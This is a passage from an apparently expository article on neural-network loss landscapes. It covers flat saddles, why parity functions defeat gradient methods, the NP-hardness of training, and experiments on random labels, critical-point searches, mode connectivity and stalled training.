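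The proof extends the spare-column argument from matrix factorisation. At a critical point of minimum norm that is not a global minimum, some connections have an unused direction, which the nodes at both ends ignore. One takes a connected group of N nodes linked by such connections, as large as possible, and changes every node in it by an amount t along the unused directions. If only some of the nodes changed, the output would stay the same, because a changed node would send its signal to an unchanged neighbour that ignores it. Changing all N adds tᴺU to the output, and choosing U to reduce the error lowers the loss by an amount proportional to tᴺ.

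When N = 2, this is the usual escape from a strict saddle. A larger group can give a much flatter saddle, and the theorem does not limit how flat it can be.

The minimum-norm condition excludes weights that have no effect now but would interfere with later learning. In one of Furman and colleagues' examples, a central node combines the outputs of three outer nodes, each a 3 by 3 matrix. The target is a sum of three terms, and the network has fitted two of them, leaving a loss of ½. The central node also has six idle weights, which multiply signals that are currently zero. If the outer nodes send small signals of size m for the third term, the idle weights turn them into unwanted outputs that raise the loss by order m². Progress on the third term lowers the loss by at most order m³, so the point is a spurious local minimum.

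Setting the six idle weights to zero leaves the output unchanged and reduces the sum of squared weights from 14 to 8. Raising one weight in each of the four nodes from 0 to t then adds t⁴ times the missing term, and the loss falls to ½(1 − t⁴)². Furman and colleagues prove that such a path exists from any parameter setting with nonzero loss. The path is continuous and reaches a lower loss without the loss rising on the way. As in wide ReLU networks, it may begin with a long level stretch, and gradient descent does not move along that stretch.

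Minimum norm is equivalent to a balance between the weights at the two ends of every connection. For a product vw, the condition is v² = w². Gradient flow preserves this balance, and weight decay shrinks any imbalance exponentially fast. But the theorem does not cover the loss with weight decay added, which can have spurious minima even in deep linear networks. Without weight decay, a run from an ordinary random start is not exactly balanced. The theorem also requires that the network can represent the target exactly. Otherwise, even a tree whose connections each carry a single number can have spurious minima.

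### Why gradients reveal little about a parity

There are 2ᵈ parity functions on d bits, one for each subset of the bits. Gaussian elimination can easily find the right subset from roughly d labelled examples, because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2.

Gradient descent on the population loss uses only averages. Michael Kearns's statistical-query model describes learners of this kind, which receive the averages of chosen functions of the input and label, possibly with a small error, instead of individual examples. Kearns proved in 1998 that no such learner can learn parities efficiently.

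Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, explained the difficulty directly in terms of gradients. Under the squared loss, the gradient at given weights depends on the target h only through the average of h(x) times the gradient of the network's output. Any two parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so as functions they are orthogonal. Their squared correlations with any fixed function therefore add up to at most that function's average square. If G² is the average squared length of the output's gradient, the variance of the loss gradient across the 2ᵈ parities is at most

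G²/2ᵈ.

For 30 bits, the standard deviation is at most G/32,768. Almost every parity gives nearly the same gradient, so the gradient contains very little information about which parity is the target. This holds at every parameter setting and for every architecture, whether or not the landscape has spurious minima. Adding neurons or skip connections does not help unless it makes G enormous.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 10d hidden neurons, more than enough to represent any parity. On inputs of about 30 bits, the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. A similar bound also holds for Gaussian inputs when the target is a rapidly oscillating function of an unknown linear combination of the inputs.

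The limit does not always apply to SGD, which uses individual examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that SGD cannot go beyond statistical queries when its batches are large relative to the precision of its gradients, but that with fine enough precision it can simulate any algorithm that learns from samples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) constructs a starting point from which SGD learns parities. Constructions like this can make the network carry out Gaussian elimination, which has little to do with ordinary training.

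### One fixed parity

Kearns's theorem is about the whole class of parities. It cannot show that any particular parity is hard to learn, because a learner could have that function built in. In practice, though, networks also fail to learn the parity of all the bits, which is a single known function.

In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) studied a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to learn a fixed parity from a random Gaussian start with Gaussian noise added at each step. Their loss is minus the correlation between the output and the parity, so an output uncorrelated with the parity gives 0 and an exact fit gives −1. A network with k + 1 neurons can fit a parity of k bits exactly. But they proved that the loss almost certainly stays within e^(−k/18) of 0 during training unless the width, the number of steps or another training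 parameter is exponentially large in k.

A hidden neuron's gradient depends on how strongly the parity correlates with the neuron being on. For a random weight vector and no offset, the mean square of this correlation is below 6e^(−k/4). The correlation is much stronger for some weight vectors, such as the one with equal weights on the relevant bits, but these are so rare that training behaves almost like a random walk.

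The theorem's constants are far from sharp. With 100 neurons, unit noise variance and a million steps, it applies only to parities of about 2,000 bits or more, while in experiments training fails at about 30 bits. The theorem also depends on the noise and the special loss.

### A saddle that gets flatter with every input

Furman and colleagues' example is the parity of all n bits, where n is a power of two and at least 4. They examine the point where every weight in the tree is ½. The network then outputs (½, ½) for every input, which reflects that both answers are equally common but doesn't indicate which inputs give which answer.

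This point is a saddle of order at least n/2, meaning that within a small distance s the loss can fall by at most a constant times s^(n/2 + 1). Each of the n/2 nodes at the bottom of the tree reads two bits. If any one of them keeps its equal weights, it ignores its bits, and no change elsewhere can make the output correlate with the error. The same is true of the node at the top, so all of these nodes must change together before the loss can fall. Furman and colleagues conjecture that all n − 1 nodes in the tree must change together, and numerical checks with 4 and 8 bits are consistent with this.

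A special family of weights shows the connection to depth. Let each node be a mixture of the uninformative node and an XOR gate, with a share sᵢ of XOR. The loss is then proportional to

(s₁s₂⋯sₙ₋₁ − 1)².

For n bits, this is the loss of a deep linear network with n − 1 layers of one weight each, so four bits give three weights. Gradient descent that starts in this family stays in it.

Shamir (2018) proved in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* that training a linear network with one weight per layer from a standard random start almost always takes a number of steps exponential in the depth, although the loss has no spurious minima. Such a network multiplies its input by the product of its weights. A standard normal weight has an average magnitude of about 0.8, so the product of 100 independent ones has an average magnitude of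 about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is also tiny, because it contains the product of all the other weights. Starting every weight near 1 does not help if the product needs to reach −1, because the weights shrink together and the gradient nearly vanishes before one of them turns negative.

Learning parity from a random start in the special family therefore takes exponentially many steps. But the family has zero volume in the full parameter space, so this result does not establish how long training takes from an ordinary start.

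Wider layers can avoid the exponential slowdown, because a matrix can go around the flat region near zero that a single number must cross to change sign. Shamir trained products of two to eight matrices, each 25 by 25, towards minus the identity. The number of steps seemed to grow exponentially with depth from a standard random start and from a start very close to the identity, but not when the starting matrices varied more around the identity. Experiments with other objectives suggested that exponential slowdowns are not especially common.

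### The cost of a degenerate saddle

Suppose the loss near a saddle falls as sᵏ along some direction, where s is the distance from the saddle. Gradient flow then moves along that direction at speed ksᵏ⁻¹. For a strict saddle, k is 2 and s grows exponentially. For larger k, the movement is extremely slow at first. The table gives the time to get from s = 0.1 to s = 1, using the smallest k that Furman and colleagues' bound allows for parity.

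| Saddle | k | Time |
|---|---|---|
| strict saddle | 2 | 1.2 |
| parity of 4 bits | 3 | 3 |
| parity of 8 bits | 5 | 67 |
| parity of 16 bits | 9 | about 159,000 |
| parity of 32 bits | 17 | about 4 × 10¹² |

The general guarantees for escaping saddles in polynomial time apply to strict saddles. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017) proves that gradient descent with occasional random perturbations finds an approximate second-order critical point in a number of steps that grows only polylogarithmically with the number of parameters. The starting points from which gradient descent would get stuck form a thin band around the saddle, and a random perturbation is unlikely to land in that band. But a non-strict saddle is a second-order critical point, so the algorithm may stop there.

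In *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization*, Anandkumar and Ge (2016) gave an algorithm that uses third derivatives to also escape saddles where the loss first falls at third order, such as the origin of (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)². If the product has four weights instead of three, the loss at the origin first falls at fourth order, and the algorithm can stop there.

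They also proved that finding a fourth-order local minimum is NP-hard in general. Where the first three derivatives of a smooth function vanish, the function is approximated nearby, up to a constant, by a polynomial whose terms all have degree four, and deciding whether such a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard. Adding ‖x‖⁶ to the polynomial keeps the minima of the sum within a bounded region. If the polynomial is never negative, the origin is the only fourth-order local minimum of the sum. Otherwise, the sum is negative at every fourth-order local minimum, so finding one would show whether the polynomial is ever negative.

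This worst-case result does not explain why parity is hard for a tree tensor network. At the all-½ saddle, it is easy to find a way to lower the loss, since Furman and colleagues' proof allows U to correct the output for a single input. But that corrects only one of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ entries in the network's table of outputs, so the average loss hardly changes.

Furman and colleagues suggest that flat saddles explain why some targets are hard to learn, but they do not prove that training from a typical start comes near this saddle. They also note that noise may carry training past a flat saddle. Removing spurious minima still helps SGD because, in the usual model of its noise, the time to leave a strict local minimum grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it, and a saddle has no barrier.

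### What hardness implies for a universal guarantee

Fitting a finite dataset can be computationally hard even for a tiny network. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that deciding whether a network of three threshold neurons can fit a given dataset is NP-complete. Threshold neurons have no useful gradient, but Manurangsi and Reichman showed in 2018 that training two ReLU neurons under the squared loss is also NP-hard, even when an exact fit exists.

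These results limit what a landscape theorem can prove. If a smooth loss has no spurious minima and its saddles all have enough negative curvature, perturbed gradient descent reaches a global minimum in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, an NP-hard training problem must therefore violate one of these conditions on some datasets, whether through spurious minima, very flat saddles, or derivatives too large for this guarantee to hold. Essentially the same reasoning applies to the population loss of any network that can represent all parities, without assuming P ≠ NP.

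Therefore, no theorem can guarantee fast training for every target and every network. A convergence theorem has to restrict the targets, omit the time bound, or let the network grow with the dataset, as the theorems for very wide networks do. A wide enough network can fit any sample of parity labels. But the statistical-query limit concerns predictions on all inputs, and a network that fits the sample may still predict no better than chance on them.

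### Targets that are not worst-case

The usual reply is that nobody needs a network to learn a random parity. Practical targets may allow gradient descent to learn gradually. For example, each bit in the majority function of 31 bits has a correlation of about 0.14 with the answer, so even a crude network can start to improve. By contrast, in the parity of 31 bits, no group of 30 or fewer bits carries any information about the answer.

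Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that labels for the intermediate steps of a task can make training much faster. Each of their examples was a list of small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. Networks trained only on this label learned much more slowly as the lists grew longer, and made no progress once the lists were long enough. The same architecture learned much faster when it was also trained on the slope of each line, so it no longer had to discover all parts of the task at once.

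Some theories describe when a target provides such steps by itself. Furman and colleagues cite Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, who studied tree-shaped Boolean circuits and attribute the difference between parities and learnable targets to local correlations. They also cite work by Abbe and colleagues on "leap complexity", roughly the number of new variables a learner has to combine in one step. With bits written as 1 and −1, the function x₁x₂x₃ requires combining three variables at once, while x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ can be learned one variable at a time. In tree tensor networks, the number of nodes that must change together plays a similar role.

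The results on circuits and leaps cover particular families of functions. Furman and colleagues' theorem covers every target the network can represent, but it does not separate easy targets from hard ones. To explain practical training, a theory would have to identify a property that real data have and parities lack, then prove that this property keeps training away from very flat saddles or makes them quick to escape. Researchers would also need to measure the property in images or text before training, because otherwise calling the data "not worst-case" would only mean that training succeeded on them.

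## What measurements on trained networks show

Experiments can test some of these explanations. If training succeeds only when the network can learn the target in steps, it should fail when the labels contain no pattern.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. They gave every image a random class and trained standard image classifiers with SGD, using the same settings as for the true labels. A small Inception network and a plain network with three hidden layers fitted every random label. AlexNet, an older convolutional network, fitted 99.82% of them, and a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons fitted 99.34%. On new images, all four networks did about as well as guessing.

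On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Training took longer on random labels than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks could also fit images of pure noise.

The training loss here is cross-entropy, which cannot be negative, so a run that brings it close to zero has come close to the global minimum, even if spurious minima exist elsewhere. This is evidence for the approximate guarantee, at least for networks with more parameters than training examples. The experiment also shows that a network can fit a finite dataset whose labels follow no pattern, although predicting new labels still requires one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses the experiment as a puzzle about generalisation, since networks that can fit random labels still predict well when trained on real ones.

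The theorems on spurious valleys do not explain these results. The network with one hidden layer had about 1.2 million parameters but only 512 neurons, and the theorems require 50,000.

The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which fitted the true labels but failed to converge on random ones. A spurious minimum could have caused this, but so could a flat saddle, or a weight penalty that outweighed the reduction in loss from memorising the labels.

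### Searches for critical points

A successful training run shows only where it ended. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) used Newton's method to search for other critical points. This method approximates the loss by a quadratic function and jumps to the point where the approximation has zero gradient, so it can converge to saddles as well as minima.

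Dauphin and colleagues tested a prediction from the spin-glass model and other random functions, that critical points with higher loss have a larger share of negative Hessian eigenvalues. They used small networks and shrunken images. For handwritten digits, they ran 200 searches for critical points, half from points near training runs and half from random weights. For CIFAR-10, they started the searches from 100 partly trained networks. In both cases, the endpoints with higher loss had a larger share of negative eigenvalues.

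They also trained an autoencoder with seven hidden layers to compress its input and then reconstruct it. SGD stalled at a squared error of 1.0. They then switched to a method that escapes saddles faster by dividing the gradient along each Hessian eigenvector by the absolute value of the curvature, and the error fell to 0.57. The searches supported the approximate guarantee, and the autoencoder result supported the view that saddles are the more serious obstacle.

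Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, later found a flaw in such searches. Newton's method looks for a step p that solves g + Hp = 0, where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. If g points in a direction where the curvature is zero, no step can cancel it, and the search can stop where the gradient is not zero.

One of their examples contains the function

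x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x.

The function's slope is x³ − 6x + 9, which is zero only at x = −3. At x = √2, the curvature is zero and the slope is about 3.34, lower than at any nearby point. A search that minimises the size of the slope can get stuck there.

To see how often this happens in a network, Frye and colleagues trained an autoencoder with hidden layers of 8 and 16 neurons on 10,000 digits shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. They ran 100 searches with a more robust version of Newton's method:

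| Where the search ended | Share of searches |
|---|---|
| likely critical point | 14% |
| region where the gradient lies almost entirely in directions of zero curvature | 28% |
| neither | 58% |

The same method had worked on a linear autoencoder, where the true critical points are known. On the nonlinear autoencoder, the flattest points along the searches reproduced the pattern that Dauphin and colleagues had reported, although most of these points were not critical. The likely critical points did not fit the pattern, because their loss was as high as that of a network with all parameters at zero, yet few of the Hessian's eigenvalues at these points were negative.

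Frye and colleagues suspect that many of the points in the 2014 study were not critical points either. Their result removes much of the numerical evidence that critical points with high loss are saddles, but it does not show that training ends at bad minima.

They did find one bad minimum, in a classifier trained on 50 digits with random labels. Its loss was ln 2, or about 0.69, the loss from giving both classes equal probability. The network had three weight matrices, no offsets and weight decay. With this combination, as in a deep linear network, setting all weights to zero gives a strict local minimum, and the loss there is also ln 2. Weight decay, rather than the random labels, may therefore have caused the minimum they found.

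### Low-loss paths between solutions

Two training runs from different random starts usually end at different parameters. If the two solutions lie in separate valleys, every path between them must pass through higher loss. Two groups looked for paths that avoid this increase.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, adapted a method that chemists use to study reactions. The method places a chain of points on the straight line between two solutions and moves each point downhill, but only at right angles to the chain. Where the loss between neighbouring points is too high, it adds more points. Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks for each of several architectures on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100. For residual networks and DenseNets, in which each layer also feeds later layers directly, they found paths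 along which the training loss hardly rose and the test error increased slightly.

These solutions differed by more than the order of their neurons. For the residual networks and DenseNets, two solutions had at most 70% of their misclassified test images in common.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that a path with a single bend could connect two solutions while keeping loss and test error nearly constant. They trained the position of the bend by repeatedly picking a random point on the path and taking a gradient step to lower the loss there. On the straight line between two solutions for CIFAR-10, test error rose to 90%, no better than guessing, for VGG-16, a network without skip connections. It rose to 80% for a 158-layer residual network and to 66% for a wide residual network.

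Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) later showed, in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, that many separately trained networks can be joined through multi-dimensional regions of low loss. *Essential barrier height and a probabilistic approach in characterizing potential landscape* (2023) estimated barrier heights statistically instead of using explicit paths, and found that they were generally lower in large networks than in small ones.

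These results favour the weaker guarantee. They resemble the theorems on non-increasing paths in wide networks, but hold for much narrower networks than the theorems require. However, every path connects two solutions found by training. Such experiments would not reveal a flat spurious minimum or a spurious valley that training never enters.

### What two-dimensional plots hide

Researchers often plot the loss over a plane in parameter space to illustrate these landscapes. Sun and colleagues reproduce plots by Li and colleagues, who chose two random directions around a trained network and rescaled them to match the size of its weights. The plot is rugged for a 110-layer network without skip connections, which is hard to train, but has smooth and nearly convex contours for a 121-layer DenseNet, which is easy to train.

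A plot of the loss over a random plane can miss the only direction in which the loss decreases. The expected curvature in a random direction is the average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If a network has a million parameters, and one eigenvalue is −1,000 while the rest are 1, the average is about 0.999. Almost every random plane then shows a bowl, even though the point is a strict saddle with a steep descent direction.

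The choice of plane can also create apparent barriers. When Garipov and colleagues plotted the plane through three trained networks, each solution appeared to sit in its own basin. In a different plane through two of the same solutions, a curved path of low loss connected them. Plots can suggest why one architecture is easier to train than another, but they cannot show that a landscape has no spurious minima, so they do not establish which of the four views is correct.

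### Looking for bad minima on purpose

Some researchers tried to make training fail. In *Local minima in training of neural networks*, Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016) constructed datasets on which the loss has poor local minima. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) kept the standard datasets but changed the starting weights.

They first trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, which reached a loss of 1.57. They then built a ReLU network that computed the same function, with offsets large enough to keep every neuron on for every training image. This is the affine-fit construction from the three-point example, applied to real photographs. Further training barely changed the loss, and every neuron stayed on. Other unusual starts led to poor results as well:

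| Network and starting weights | Loss at start | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, standard start | 4.60 | 0.006 |
| Fully connected, copy of the linear classifier | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Fully connected, offsets raised by 20 | 31.2 | 2.33 |
| Fully connected, random offsets between −50 and 50 | 51.4 | 2.32 |
| 18-layer residual network, standard start | 2.30 | 0.0001 |
| 18-layer residual network, random offsets between −10 and 10 | 13.0 | 2.30 |

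A network that gives each of ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, so several of these networks learned essentially nothing.

Some of these endpoints may not be local minima. For the residual network, Goldblum and colleagues report only the loss and the size of the gradient, which cannot distinguish a minimum from a saddle. For the copy of the linear classifier, they estimated the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at 0.0156 and the largest at about 113,599. The smaller is about one seven-millionth of the larger, which is close to the rounding error of the single-precision arithmetic common in deep learning. Their proof that every local minimum of the linear classifier corresponds to one in the larger network is better evidence that this endpoint is a minimum.

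The experiment supports the view that spurious minima are typical of nonlinear networks, since standard architectures have them on standard data. But networks with standard starting weights avoided them. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that practitioners have tuned starting weights and optimisers over time to avoid bad minima. The result also supports the view that the path of training matters more than the landscape as a whole.

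### Physics problems where training stalls

Training sometimes fails from ordinary initialisations too. A physics-informed neural network represents the unknown solution of a differential equation. Its loss usually measures how far its output is from satisfying the equation. For some physical systems, the solution also minimises an energy, which can serve as the loss instead.

In *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) compared both losses on two problems, using tanh networks with two hidden layers. The first problem was a one-dimensional equation of the kind that describes steady temperatures. For this problem, they trained networks of width 5 and 20 ten times for each combination of loss and optimiser. The optimisers were plain gradient descent and Adam, which uses momentum and adapts the step size for each parameter. No run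 got stuck at a bad minimum.

The second problem was the twisting of a rubber-like disc. Gradient descent got stuck on the energy loss at widths of 8 and 25, but not on the equation loss. Adam was more reliable. In a separate test, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard shrank the starting weights by random factors, and four of the 20 runs stalled, two with each loss. The weights in these four runs never grew as large as in the successful ones.

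Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard describe the points where training stalled as local minima, but the loss curve would also be level near a very flat saddle, and in deep linear networks such saddles occur where the weights are small. The failures are evidence against a guarantee that covers every objective, but without curvature measurements at those points, we cannot tell whether minima or saddles caused them. Random two-dimensional plots around the successful solutions did not reveal the problem, because they showed smooth bowls for both losses.

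### Large models that stop early

All these experiments used networks small by current standards. For transformers, the architecture behind large language models, the closest measurements come from the fine-tuning studies described earlier. The rank-4 MPNet run still had negative curvature at the end, so training had stopped before reaching a local minimum. But neither that study nor the set of RoBERTa experiments shows what happens when a language model trains from scratch.

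Developers usually stop training a large language model when it has used its planned amount of computation, often while the loss is still falling. The final loss then depends partly on how quickly training reduced it, which a guarantee about minima does not address. Even much smaller networks may stop short of a critical point. During ordinary training of Frye and colleagues' autoencoder, the squared length of the gradient never fell below 0.0001, a million times their threshold for a likely critical point. This favours the view that minima are the wrong thing to study, at least for explaining where such runs end.

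A low final loss does not prove that training reached a global minimum either, as the spurious minima of the student networks showed. The check used for random labels works only when the network can bring the loss close to zero. A language model usually trains on far more text than it can memorise, so the lowest loss it could reach is unknown. If a longer run of the same model reaches a lower loss, the shorter run was not permanently trapped. If it does not, the cause could be a spurious minimum, a flat saddle or the limit of what the model can represent.
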